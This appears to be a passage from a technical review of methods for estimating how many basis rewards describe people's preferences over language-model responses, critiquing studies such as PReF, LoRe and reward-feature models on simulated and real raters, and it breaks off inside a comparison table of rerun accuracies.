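When most of the error is noise, a model can capture much more of people's preferences while its total accuracy barely changes. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how people combine scores on separate criteria into an overall rating. Instead of assuming the usual linear formula, it allows any function that never falls when a criterion's score rises. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, this reduced the error not due to noise by as much as 69%, but the improvement was modest compared with the noise.

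### What noise alone produces

Suppose 500 raters judge the same 200 pairs by tossing coins. The largest singular value of their table of ±1 votes is about √500 + √200 ≈ 36.5, and the smallest is about √500 − √200 ≈ 8.2.

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) covers tables of noise that also contain a real factor, meaning a set of rater weights multiplied by a set of pair scores. It proves that if the factor's singular value θ is below a threshold, the table's largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, and the corresponding singular vectors are nearly perpendicular to the factor's. For an n × m table with noise variance 1/m, the threshold is (n/m)^(1/4). Votes have a variance of about 1, so the singular values and the threshold are √m times larger. For N raters and M pairs, the threshold is therefore (NM)^(1/4), which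 here is (500 × 200)^(1/4) = 17.8.

If a factor shifts the mean vote by s (root mean square over all raters and pairs), its singular value is s√(NM), or 316s. The factor is detectable only if s exceeds 17.8/316 = 0.056. A shift of that size means a rater chooses one response 52.8% of the time instead of 50%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.11.

Now suppose each rater judges a random 5% of the pairs (p = 0.05) and the analyst puts zeros in the empty cells. The factor's singular value shrinks from θ to pθ. The noise variance falls to about p, which lowers the detection threshold to √p × 17.8. The factor is therefore detectable only if θ exceeds 17.8/√0.05 = 79.5, which means a shift of about 0.25, or a typical preference of about 62.5% to 37.5%.

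For a fixed number of votes T, the smallest detectable shift is (NM)^(1/4)/√T, so votes that fill a small table can detect a smaller shift than votes spread over a large one. Using the same 5,000 votes to fill a table of 100 raters and 50 pairs would lower the limit from 0.25 to 0.12, although 100 raters may not include people with rarer tastes. For the 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment, the formula gives about 0.34 if each judgment counts as one ±1 vote. The true limit is probably higher, because the formula is unreliable with only about seven answers per rater.

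Using known features of the responses can lower the detection limit. If a factor depends only on 20 such features, the analyst can reduce the 200 columns to 20 without weakening the factor. The threshold becomes (500 × 20)^(1/4) = 10, and the smallest detectable shift in the complete table falls from 0.056 to 0.032. This improvement applies only to tastes that the features capture.

A factor can be detectable and still be hard to estimate. In the complete table, a factor at twice the threshold has a true singular value of 35.6, but noise inflates the observed value to about 45.2. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas give a squared cosine between estimate and truth of 0.81 for the pair scores and 0.67 for the rater weights. If the analyst splits the raters into two groups of 250, the two estimates of the pair scores will have a cosine of only about 0.67, so imperfect agreement between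 halves doesn't prove that a factor is spurious. All these figures are approximations for large tables with equal noise in every cell, whereas real votes are less noisy where preferences are strong.

### Reading an elbow

A common way to choose a rank is to plot the singular values in descending order and cut where the curve bends. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, point out that this bend lies near the edge of the noise, which is 36.5 in the example, and prove that a higher cutoff reconstructs the underlying table more accurately. For a 200 by 500 table, that cutoff is 1.8974 × √500 = 42.4, which corresponds to a vote shift of 0.10. Factors with shifts between 0.056 and 0.10 are real and detectable, but including them at their observed strength makes the reconstruction worse. The best cutoff for reconstruction can therefore undercount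 the factors.

If the average reward is still in the table, the plot usually has an elbow after the first dimension, which mainly shows that raters agree about many pairs. In the example, average votes with a root mean square of 0.4 across pairs have a singular value of about 126, far above all the others.

Uneven participation can also create an elbow when the answers share no structure. Suppose ten raters answer all 200 pairs, the other 490 answer ten pairs each, and everyone answers at random. If the missing answers were spread evenly, the largest singular value from noise would be about 9.6. But the ten busy raters produce ten singular values between about 11 and 17, so the table seems to have ten factors. Nadakuditi (2013) warns in *OptShrink* that a wrong model of the noise leads to an overestimate of the rank. Any elbow, including the one at six functions in a version of PRISM augmented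 with simulated judgments, therefore needs a comparison with shuffled data.

### What the logistic curve adds

Applying a singular value decomposition directly to votes can produce extra dimensions, even with unlimited data. For example, this can happen when two groups share the same ranking but the careful group's reward gaps are three times as large as the careless group's.

| | Close pair | Clear pair |
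|---|---|---|
| Careless raters, reward gap | 1 | 3 |
| Careful raters, reward gap | 3 | 9 |
| Careless raters, mean vote | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Careful raters, mean vote | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The matrix of reward gaps has rank one because its rows are proportional, but the rows of mean votes are not proportional because no vote can exceed 1. With 250 raters of each kind and 100 pairs of each kind, the second singular value of the mean votes is about 34, nearly twice the noise threshold. An analyst would therefore find a second dimension of taste even though all the raters have the same taste.

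Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the logistic function changes both the direction and the number of a matrix's dimensions. The extra dimensions come from the cubic and higher terms in the mean vote, which is g/2 − g³/24 + … for small reward gaps g. If the gaps have rank K, their cubes can have rank K(K + 1)(K + 2)/6, which is 120 for K = 8. At a gap of 1, the cubic term is only 8% of the linear term, so the probabilities are approximately low-rank when preferences are weak. The approximation gets worse as preferences get stronger.

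Fan and colleagues use this approximation deliberately. They estimate a low-rank matrix of probabilities by least squares, convert each probability back to a reward gap, and average the gaps to get item scores. In their analysis, the error from keeping only R dimensions shrinks as R grows, and faster for smoother preferences. This method can estimate rewards well, but R is not the number of basis rewards. Their test of one rater's preference between two items requires the rank of the reward gaps themselves, which they assume is known.

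It is safer to keep the logistic function inside the model and fit the rewards by likelihood. Shenfeld and colleagues do this and use the decomposition of the votes only as a starting point. The average reward should also go inside the logistic function, because subtracting average votes would leave the careful and careless groups with a deviation that isn't proportional to the average.

### The rank that predicts best

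The rank that predicts best depends on the amount of data as well as on the raters. Suppose raters differ along four dimensions, each of which shifts the mean vote by 0.2. In a complete table of 500 raters and 200 pairs, all four are well above the 0.10 needed for reconstruction. With only 5% of the votes, none reaches the detection limit of 0.25, so the estimated rank falls from four to zero even though the raters are the same.

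To check whether the amount of data limits the estimated rank, the analyst can refit the models on a quarter, half and all of the answers. If the best rank keeps rising as answers are added, it is better treated as a lower bound. If it levels off but the residuals still predict raters' repeated judgments, the missing structure may be too varied for a small basis, or the features may not capture it.

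Conversely, rank can overstate the number of ways in which people differ. If 20 raters judge responses by a single trait but each has a different cutoff for what is acceptable, their rewards can have rank 20, even though one number per rater, the cutoff, would describe them completely. Such rules are not unusual. In a study of kidney allocation that Kitch and Shah cite, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules.

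### Letting a penalty or shuffled data choose

Nuclear-norm methods choose a rank indirectly by penalizing the sum of the reward matrix's singular values. For a complete table and squared error, the solution subtracts the penalty λ from each singular value and sets negative results to zero. With λ = 36.5, singular values of 150, 45 and 36 become 113.5, 8.5 and 0, so the estimated rank is two. Oh and colleagues use the same penalty with a likelihood for rankings. That version has no such simple formula, but it also pushes weak dimensions to zero.

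The penalty shrinks strong and weak factors by the same amount. Nadakuditi's formula would shrink a singular value of 150 in the 500 by 200 example only to about 145. Analysts who tune λ for prediction may therefore lower it to preserve the strong factors, which leaves noise in the fit as extra dimensions. Prediction error may also be of little help in choosing λ. In Oh and colleagues' simulations with rank-three matrices, the error barely changed over a 256-fold range of λ. A fit that predicts well can therefore have too many or too few dimensions. Fitting models with fixed ranks above and below the chosen rank is a useful check.

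Parallel analysis, a method from psychometrics, shuffles the votes within each pair several hundred times and compares the singular values of the real data with those of the shuffled copies. The first factor counts if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value in, say, 95% of the copies. The second must exceed the second-largest value in the same share of copies, and so on until a factor fails. Shuffling doesn't change how many answers each rater gave, so the ten busy raters in the earlier example would produce the same outliers in the shuffled data and would not count as ten factors.

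Parallel analysis counts any consistent habit, such as always choosing the response on the left, as a factor. Because it uses votes, it also counts the extra dimensions that the logistic curve creates. It can miss weak factors when there is a strong one, because shuffling turns the strong factor's variation into noise, which raises the threshold for the other factors. Removing the accepted factors and repeating the comparison helps with this last problem.

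### Naming the basis rewards

Two runs on the same data can produce different basis rewards, because any invertible mixing of the basis rewards leaves the predictions unchanged if the rater weights are adjusted to match. Shenfeld and colleagues traced unusually large parameter values to this ambiguity and added a penalty on the rater weights to stabilize training. Penalizing both factors, as in the procedure above, still allows any rotation of the basis, since rotations do not change sums of squares.

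Ordering the dimensions by singular value picks out one rotation, but that rotation is stable only if the singular values are clearly different. When factors are equally strong, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem guarantees recovery only of the space they span. If one half of the raters yields a "humor" dimension and a "warmth" dimension and the other half yields two mixtures of them, the two subspaces may still agree almost perfectly. It is better to test whether an independently measured trait, such as length, lies within the shared subspace than to name single dimensions, because the result does not depend on the rotation.

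### One reward with equal capacity

A model with eight basis rewards may beat a model with one only because it is more flexible. If each basis reward is a separate neural network, eight may describe the text better than one even when all raters agree. The right control is a single reward for everybody with the same number of parameters and the same training data. If the basis rewards are linear in fixed features, any weighted sum of them is also linear in those features, so giving everyone the same weights adds no flexibility. The control should then include a more flexible single reward, such as a small neural network on the same features.

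Another useful control is to replace the learned basis with random rewards. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its learned basis with 100 random linear rewards, adapting the weights to categories such as humor and scientific rigor with five labeled comparisons from each category. With features from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, a single trained reward was right 71.4% of the time, random rewards 84.8% or 77.1% depending on how the researchers drew them, and the learned basis 90.0%. Random rewards therefore achieved up to 72% of the learned basis's improvement over the single reward. With features from an ordinary language model, random rewards did worse than the single reward (63.0% against 74.6%), and the learned basis reached 79.6%. The learned basis is useful, but the researchers adapted the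 weights to benchmark categories rather than to individual people.

### Principal components of pooled comparisons

Luo and colleagues' method, Decomposed Reward Models, uses 550,000 comparisons with labels from both people and GPT models. It does not use information about who made each choice. For every comparison, the method subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one to get a vector z. The eigenvectors of the matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ] serve as basis rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training (2025)*, a survey, describes them as capturing "the main axes of variation in human preferences."

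But Σ contains no information about which response anyone preferred, because reversing a choice changes z to −z, and (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. The matrix would be the same if every rater had tossed a coin. Subtracting the mean of z first lets the choices affect the result, but only by removing the average direction of preference, and it still does not distinguish one rater from another.

The components therefore describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ. If the responses vary greatly in length, length can be the first component even if nobody cares about it. If raters disagree strongly about humor but few pairs differ in it, humor may appear only in a late component. A rapidly falling spectrum means the response differences are approximately low-rank in feature space. This can happen whether the raters share one taste or have hundreds.

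Luo and colleagues also argue mathematically for the connection with preferences. They assume that z has mean zero and use the approximation 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ + cx to argue that the best reward direction w is an eigenvector of Σ, though they describe the connection as approximate. However, c is −¼, and with that sign the equation has only the solution w = 0. This solution is also optimal without the approximation, because the logarithm of the logistic function is concave, so when z has mean zero, no direction does better on average than w = 0. If w must have length one and the reward gaps are small, the best direction is the one with the least variance, which is the last principal component.

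The first component nevertheless predicted 73.5% of the choices in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, compared with 73.3% for a reward trained on the same features. This is probably because the features came from a model trained on preferences, so good and bad responses were already far apart in feature space. Choosing the sign of each component also requires preference labels, because an eigenvector and its negative are equally valid.

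To study differences between people, the analyst would need to fit separate weights for each rater, subtract the average weights and find the principal components of what remains. Those components would describe how raters differ, but errors in the estimated weights would also add dimensions. The analyst would still need the shuffled-identity control and a check on unseen raters.

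## Fits to simulated raters, where low rank is built in

Researchers usually test personalization methods on simulated raters, partly because few datasets have many people judging the same pairs of responses. With simulated raters, they can generate as many answers as they need, and they know how the raters' preferences arise. But they also determine the rank of the rewards, either through a formula or through instructions to a language model. A good low-rank fit to simulated raters therefore shows that the fitting method works, but it isn't evidence that people's rewards have low rank.

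### Where the rank comes from

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark of 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from different language models. Ten existing reward models score every response, and a simulated rater's reward is a weighted average of the ten scores. The reward matrix therefore has rank at most ten, however many raters are simulated.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that sum to one, with a parameter α that controls how unequal they are. The expected sum of a rater's squared weights is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α). This sum would be 1 if each rater followed only one reward model and 0.1 if each weighted all ten equally. It is 0.70 at α = 0.05, the value in Zollo and colleagues' personalization experiments. *PAFO* (2026) uses the same construction with α = 0.001, which gives 0.99, so its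 100 simulated raters are in effect ten types.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) simulates raters using 13 features that a program can compute from the text, including the response's length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters. A rater always chooses the response with the higher total, so the choices contain no noise. Because there are only 13 features, the rewards have rank at most 13.

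Shenfeld and colleagues set the rank less directly in their Attributes dataset. They defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as verbose and concise, or formal and informal. Each simulated rater prefers two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 combinations. For each combination, they told GPT-4o that it had those preferences and had it judge the same 100 pairs. If GPT-4o adds the two traits to a general sense of quality, and opposite traits are exact opposites, the rank is at most eight, with one basis reward per attribute and one for quality. Shenfeld and colleagues fit eight basis rewards. If opposite traits are not exact opposites, the rank can reach 14, and interactions between traits can raise it further.

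In all three populations, the rater weights vary equally in every direction the design allows. There are nine such directions in PersonalLLM, because the weights must sum to one, 13 in Barreto and colleagues' simulation, and seven in Attributes. Any differences between the singular values therefore come from the responses and the scoring. In PersonalLLM, for example, changing α rescales the deviations from the average rater but barely changes the relative sizes of their singular values, which depend on how the ten reward models differ from one another.

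Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated raters with people on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. The simulated population's answers scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to those of the US public, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But the score is calculated from the distribution of answers to each question separately, so it does not test the pattern across questions, which determines the rank. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their raters closely match human behavior.

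### PReF and the elbow at six

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for Personalization via Reward Factorization. It starts with a matrix A of choices that has a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition gives the best rank-J approximation, A ≈ UΣVᵀ. The rows of UΣ^½ are the starting rater weights, and the columns of Σ^½Vᵀ are the starting scores of the pairs. A neural network with J outputs learns to reproduce those scores from the text. The last step adjusts the network and the rater weights together to maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.

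For an unseen rater, PReF keeps the network fixed and fits only the J weights, using ordinary logistic regression. For each question, it looks for the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain given the rater's earlier answers. Fifteen answers to questions chosen this way gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions.

On Attributes, PReF scored 77% after five answers from an unseen rater and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning (VPL), which encodes a rater's answers as a hidden vector, rose from 78% to 80%, and the ideal-point model PAL rose from 56% to 61%. The paper's text describes the measure as the area under the ROC curve, but the table's caption describes it as a win rate. PAL's low scores are weak evidence about whether people have ideal points, because some simulated raters wanted verbose or concise responses but none wanted a medium length.

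The learned basis also resembled the one Shenfeld and colleagues had built in. They showed GPT-4 the responses at either end of each principal component of the basis rewards and asked it to name the difference. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness," which match two of the seven attributes.

PReF's result on its other dataset, a version of PRISM, looks the most like a measurement of human rank. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of basis rewards, using up to 40 answers from each unseen rater. Predictions improved as basis rewards were added, with diminishing returns after about six. The singular values of the training data had an elbow at about the same number. The researchers suggest that these values could be used to choose the number of basis rewards.

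This elbow comes from a version of PRISM augmented with 50 language-model annotations per prompt, so it does not measure human preferences. The researchers selected 2,262 controversial prompts, took an existing response to each and had Qwen 2.5 7B revise it to suit a randomly chosen PRISM participant. They then gave GPT-4o the profiles of 50 participants, one at a time, and asked whether that person would prefer the original or the revised response. Fifty labels for each of 2,262 pairs make 113,100, which accounts for all of the roughly 110,000 choices in the dataset. People supplied the prompts and profiles but apparently made none of the choices.

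The elbow also does not establish the rank of GPT-4o's own judgments. The labels fill about 3% of the table, so by the formula in the previous section, a dimension would have to shift the mean vote by about 0.13 to stand out from noise, which corresponds to choosing one response 56.5% of the time. GPT-4o could distinguish the profiles in many weaker ways without affecting the visible part of the spectrum. The prediction test agrees with the elbow, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same sparse labels and the test allowed only 40 answers per unseen rater.

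PReF has no separate term for the average reward either, so one of its six basis rewards may mostly represent what all the profiles share. In that case, the profiles would differ along about five dimensions.

On this dataset, an LLM judge preferred PReF's responses to non-personalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the system prompts PRISM participants wrote for themselves won 61.9% of the time. So PReF can learn what a simulated rater will choose, but a participant's own instructions might do better if the participant were the judge.

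### The test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons were used to fit the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 to test them. In the test, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's normal response and a personalized revision of it, which PReF selected from a pool of revisions written with random combinations of traits. They preferred the personalized revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

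PReF learned the basis rewards entirely from the simulated Attributes raters, so the study shows that a basis built from style traits can be useful to people. This is only indirect evidence about rank, because a basis can help if it contains one or two tastes that matter to a volunteer, even if it leaves out 50 others. The study did not compare different numbers of basis rewards, so it can't show how many the volunteers needed.

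The win rate might not depend on differences between the volunteers. If most of them liked concise answers, for example, concise revisions for everyone could also have beaten GPT-4o. Revision itself might also improve a response, and only the personalized responses had been revised. A better control would give each volunteer revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights. If those won less often, the difference would be due to personalization.

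The results also varied widely between people. The confidence interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent comparisons with the same win rate. A histogram of 25 participants' results shows that some preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes may not include any that matter to the indifferent group. If so, these volunteers' tastes lie partly outside the basis, and the study is some evidence that seven style attributes are too few.

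### Recovering 13 known features

Barreto and colleagues' simulation is a cleaner test of the fitting method because they know the exact rewards. Their reward-feature model never sees the 13 features. It learns d features of its own from the raters' choices, using a language model with 2 billion parameters and 60,829 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses. In the standard setup, 60 raters label the training pairs and each likes any given feature with probability 0.7. The researchers then freeze the learned features, fit weights for 500 unseen raters and predict their choices on new pairs. With 32 learned features, accuracy rose with the number of answers from each unseen rater:

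| Answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

A single reward for everybody reached 62.6%. Personalization did worse than that with five answers and better with ten. These raters never contradict themselves, so perfect knowledge of their rewards would give 100%. The 21-point shortfall at 90 answers comes from imperfectly learned features or weights rather than too low a rank, because 32 learned features are more than enough to represent the 13 real ones.

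When Barreto and colleagues moved the probability that a simulated rater likes a feature towards one half, where raters disagree most, accuracy barely fell for models with 32 or more learned features but fell further for models with fewer. The true rank was at most 13, so the number of learned features that predicts well can be much larger than the rank. One likely reason is that the network spreads an imperfectly learned feature, such as the share of synonyms, over several outputs. If the same model fitted to human preferences worked best with 32 features, that would not show that human rewards have rank 32.

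Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the features must be learned from data that identifies the raters. They trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted a separate last layer for each unseen rater. With ten answers per rater, this reached 62.9%, almost the same as the single reward's 62.6%. The reward-feature model reached 70.5% with the same number of answers. The researchers conclude that features learned without rater identities cannot capture how the population varies.

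This may be because the average rater in the simulation likes all 13 features equally, so a model trained on pooled choices only has to learn their sum. It can predict the average well without keeping length and adverbs separate, and if it doesn't keep them separate, no choice of weights can separate them afterwards. But the pooled model also has 1,024 features, and ten answers per rater are far too few to fit that many weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the features lacked the necessary information or the raters gave too few answers to find it. Reducing the pooled features to 32 dimensions, or collecting hundreds of answers from each rater, would help distinguish the two explanations.

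The learned features also worked on responses from a different source. Barreto and colleagues generated up to 40 responses to each test prompt with other language models, then used the reward-feature model to pick the best one for each unseen rater. Its choices beat those of the single reward, and the advantage grew with the number of responses.

These experiments and PReF's results on Attributes show that when raters share a small basis, a model can learn a usable version of it from their choices alone and apply it to unseen raters, but they cannot show that people share such a basis. If the reward-feature model had failed, the cause would have been the training or the amount of data, because the rewards had rank 13 or less by construction. A harder test would include some simulated raters whose tastes for different responses are unrelated, and check whether the method can detect that its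 basis is inadequate.

### Reward models as raters

Barreto and colleagues simulated people somewhat more closely by using existing reward models as raters, without combining them. Developers had trained these models on human preference data, and no formula builds their scores from a common basis. For UltraFeedback, they learned features from seven reward models and adapted to an eighth with 50 of its choices, holding out each of the eight in turn. For PersonalLLM, they did the same with the ten reward models that Zollo and colleagues had mixed. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the single reward and the refitted last layer.

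This does test whether one rater's preferences can be predicted from a basis learned from others, but with only seven or nine training raters, it can't measure the rank of a population.

Because the reward models tended to agree, the researchers also removed every pair on which two or fewer of the eight models disagreed with the majority, leaving only five-to-three and four-to-four splits. A single reward can't do well on such pairs. Even if it always predicted the majority of the other seven models, it would be right for only five of the eight on a five-to-three split and for none on a four-to-four split, where leaving out any model makes the opposite side the majority. The filter therefore makes personalization look more valuable than it is on ordinary pairs. The refitted last layer is a fairer comparison because it also adapts to the unseen model.

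Barreto and colleagues note that each reward model averages over many people, which smooths out some of their differences. They conjecture that personalization would have a greater advantage with individual people. Individuals may need personalization more, but a small basis may also provide it less well. If 100 people each have independent quirks of equal size, averaging their preferences reduces the quirks to a tenth of that size and leaves shared tastes intact. Reward models may therefore fit a common basis much better than individuals do.

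### Are simulated raters simpler than people?

Several comparisons suggest that raters simulated by a language model vary less than the people they imitate, even though no formula fixes their rank. Zollo and colleagues prompted a reward model with 500 written personas and found that one response won a majority of votes on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with only about half when they used their own weighted mixtures.

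*PRISM-X* tests almost the same kind of simulation as PReF's version of PRISM uses. It recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later and had GPT-4o simulate each of them on the same tasks. The simulated raters ranked four language models in roughly the same order as the people did. But they predicted a person's judgments far less well than that person's own repeated judgments did, and they were much more alike than the people were. They also favored certain screen positions more strongly than the people did. PReF reduces this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

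Barreto and colleagues found a possible reason for the similarity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the simulated raters' choices no better than chance, even when given ten of a rater's earlier choices. When the rater instead followed GPT-4's helpfulness scores, accuracy was between 62% and 64%, and the ten examples did not meaningfully change Gemini's accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models ignore the examples and apply a default standard for what makes a good response. If language models do the same when simulating people, many supposedly different raters would have the same preferences.

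*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) directly compares the number of dimensions in people's answers and in simulated ones, although it uses survey answers instead of choices between responses. Suchecki and Florès gave a language model the attributes, including personal values, of each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and had it answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They measured dimensions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio ranges from 1, when answers vary in only one direction, to 15, when they vary equally in all 15. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

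Random error in the human answers probably accounts for part of this gap, since it adds variation in every direction. If the ratio is computed from correlations, people with the same underlying structure as Gemini's answers would have a ratio of 9.67 at a reliability of about 0.53 per answer. If the human answers are more reliable than that, some of the difference must be real. Suchecki and Florès also found that the attributes explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. When the models were asked again, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the attributes left unexplained, so generating more answers from the same profiles would not restore the missing individual differences.

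*Who Owns That?* (2026) finds a smaller gap in the same direction. It compares 108 sets of human judgments about who owns something with 120 sets from language models. Eighteen principal components explain 80% of the variation in the human answers, while 14 explain the same share for the models.

If the same holds for choices between responses, the elbow at six in PReF's data is more likely to understate than overstate the rank of human rewards. But attitudes and ownership are different from choices between responses, and neither comparison had people judge the same items twice to separate stable taste from noise. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used 1,101 preference judgments on personalized responses and found only a modest correlation between trained reward models and human ratings, which is another reason for caution about transferring results from simulations.

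## Fits to real raters of language-model responses

The most striking evidence that a small basis can describe real people's preferences comes from LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues. On PRISM, it predicted raters' choices with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single reward shared by all raters. *One Adapts to Any* and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* both report reruns of LoRe on PRISM in which it did not beat the single reward. On the Reddit TL;DR summaries, LoRe beat the single reward in all three papers, but by only 0.5 to 1.8 points in the reruns.

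### How LoRe learns a basis

LoRe uses an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, kept frozen, to turn each prompt-response pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). Bose and colleagues learn a K × 4,096 matrix A. The entries of Ae(x, y) are the response's K basis rewards, and rater i's reward is w_i·Ae(x, y), where the weights in w_i are non-negative and sum to one.

The method learns A and the training raters' weights together by minimizing

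Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + e^(−g)),

where n_i is the number of answers from rater i, the inner sum runs over those answers, and g is the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Dividing by n_i gives a rater with three answers the same influence as one with 30. For an unseen rater, A stays fixed and the same logistic loss fits only the K weights. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the response the rater chose gets the higher reward.

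On TL;DR, 20 workers supplied 100 or 150 comparisons each for learning the basis, and 20 unseen workers supplied 50 each. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and divided the rest into 643 training raters and 643 unseen raters. They used half of each person's conversations for fitting, which gave an average of 3.84 comparisons per training rater and 3.87 per unseen rater. They repeated everything with 20 random splits, and the scores had a standard deviation of about one point across splits.

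| Accuracy (%) | TL;DR, 100 answers | TL;DR, 150 answers | PRISM, training raters | PRISM, unseen raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 56.8 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Single reward for everybody | 60.0 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62.9 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 64.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

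The TL;DR columns average the results for training and unseen raters. On PRISM, LoRe scored 7 points higher than the single reward on training raters and 10 points higher on unseen raters, even though it learned the basis from the training raters alone.

The first row of the table gives a reason for caution about the PRISM figures. Skywork-Reward without further training has learned from neither group, so over 20 random splits it should score about the same on both. It scored 58.8% on the seen group and 57.3% on the unseen group, a difference of about three standard errors. The single reward's gap was larger, at 3 points, but in the reruns it was at most 0.2 points. Something other than chance may therefore have made the unseen group harder to predict in the original experiment. For example, the splits may not have been fully redrawn each time.

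### The missing rank

Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of basis rewards from a list of values between 2 and 50. They don't report which numbers they chose or the accuracy for each number on the list. The results therefore show how well the best version of LoRe predicted choices, but not whether that version had a low rank.

This omission matters a great deal on TL;DR because the basis came from 20 workers. With K = 20, every worker can have a separate reward function, so the model no longer restricts how they differ. If cross-validation picked 20 or more, LoRe's lead would be evidence that the workers have different tastes, but not that a few basis rewards can describe them.

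The same data could support a much better test. Each worker labeled about 4,000 pairs. Bose and colleagues set aside half of these for training but used only 100 or 150 per worker, to imitate a shortage of answers. Using all the training pairs would give about 40,000 comparisons from the 20 training workers. An analyst could then fit every K from 1 to 20 and see whether accuracy on new pairs stops improving well before 20. With so many answers per worker, a plateau at K = 3 would be good evidence that three basis rewards are enough for these 20 people and this task.

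### What four answers can reveal

Four answers are too few to estimate five or more weights precisely, but they can help sort a rater into one of two groups. Suppose a population has two equally common types, each type's reward is already known, and the types favor opposite responses on half of all pairs. Each rater follows their type's reward 80% of the time. A single reward predicts 80% of choices correctly when the types agree and 50% when they disagree, or 65% overall.

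A rater's answer is informative only if the types disagree about that pair. One informative answer identifies the right type 80% of the time, and three do so about 90% of the time. Averaged over how many of the four answers are informative, accuracy rises from 65% to about 74% with personalization. With unlimited answers, accuracy would reach 80%.

So a gain of 10 points from four answers is possible in principle. But this example is close to the best case, because there are only two types of rater and each type's preferences are given to the model in advance. With ten types, or weights that varied continuously, the same four answers would have to distinguish many more possibilities. LoRe also had to learn the basis from the training raters' few answers.

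Bose and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of answers from each unseen rater and report that LoRe's accuracy rises steadily on every dataset, as it should if personalization works. The most useful point on such a curve is its start, where the model has no answers from the new rater and uses the training raters' average weights, but their text does not give the accuracy there. If LoRe already scored 70% at that point, only one point of its 10-point gain would come from the rater's own answers.

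LoRe with average weights could well beat the single reward in the table, even though both are linear in the same 4,096 features. All of these experiments have fewer training comparisons than features (2,000 or 3,000 on TL;DR and about 2,470 on PRISM), so many different linear rewards can fit every training answer perfectly. Which one training produces depends on the starting point, the step size and when training stops. Learning K rewards and averaging them can lead to a different solution than learning one, and that solution may predict new answers better. Bose and colleagues list training settings for LoRe, PAL and VPL, but not for the single reward.

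The TL;DR scores suggest that part of the gap came from a poorly trained single reward. When the number of answers per training worker rose from 100 to 150, the single reward improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9, which cut LoRe's lead from 5.6 points to 2.8. If the lead came mainly from differences in taste, it should not have shrunk, because more answers should make those differences easier to learn.

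Two controls would separate these explanations, but Bose and colleagues report neither. One is to score LoRe with the same average weights for everybody, and the other is the shuffled-identity test from the section on estimation.

### What happened in the reruns

The table below gives the average accuracy for training and unseen raters in all three papers. The TL;DR rows use 150 answers per training worker. "VRF paper" means the second of the two papers with reruns, which introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF).

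| Accuracy (%) | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | VRF paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRISM** | | | |
| Raters (training / unseen) | 643 / 643 | 1,287 in two equal groups | 623 / 623 |
| Single reward | 62.5 | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| The paper's new method | LoRe | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| **TL;DR** | | | |
| Raters (training / unseen) | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
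| Single reward | 63.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
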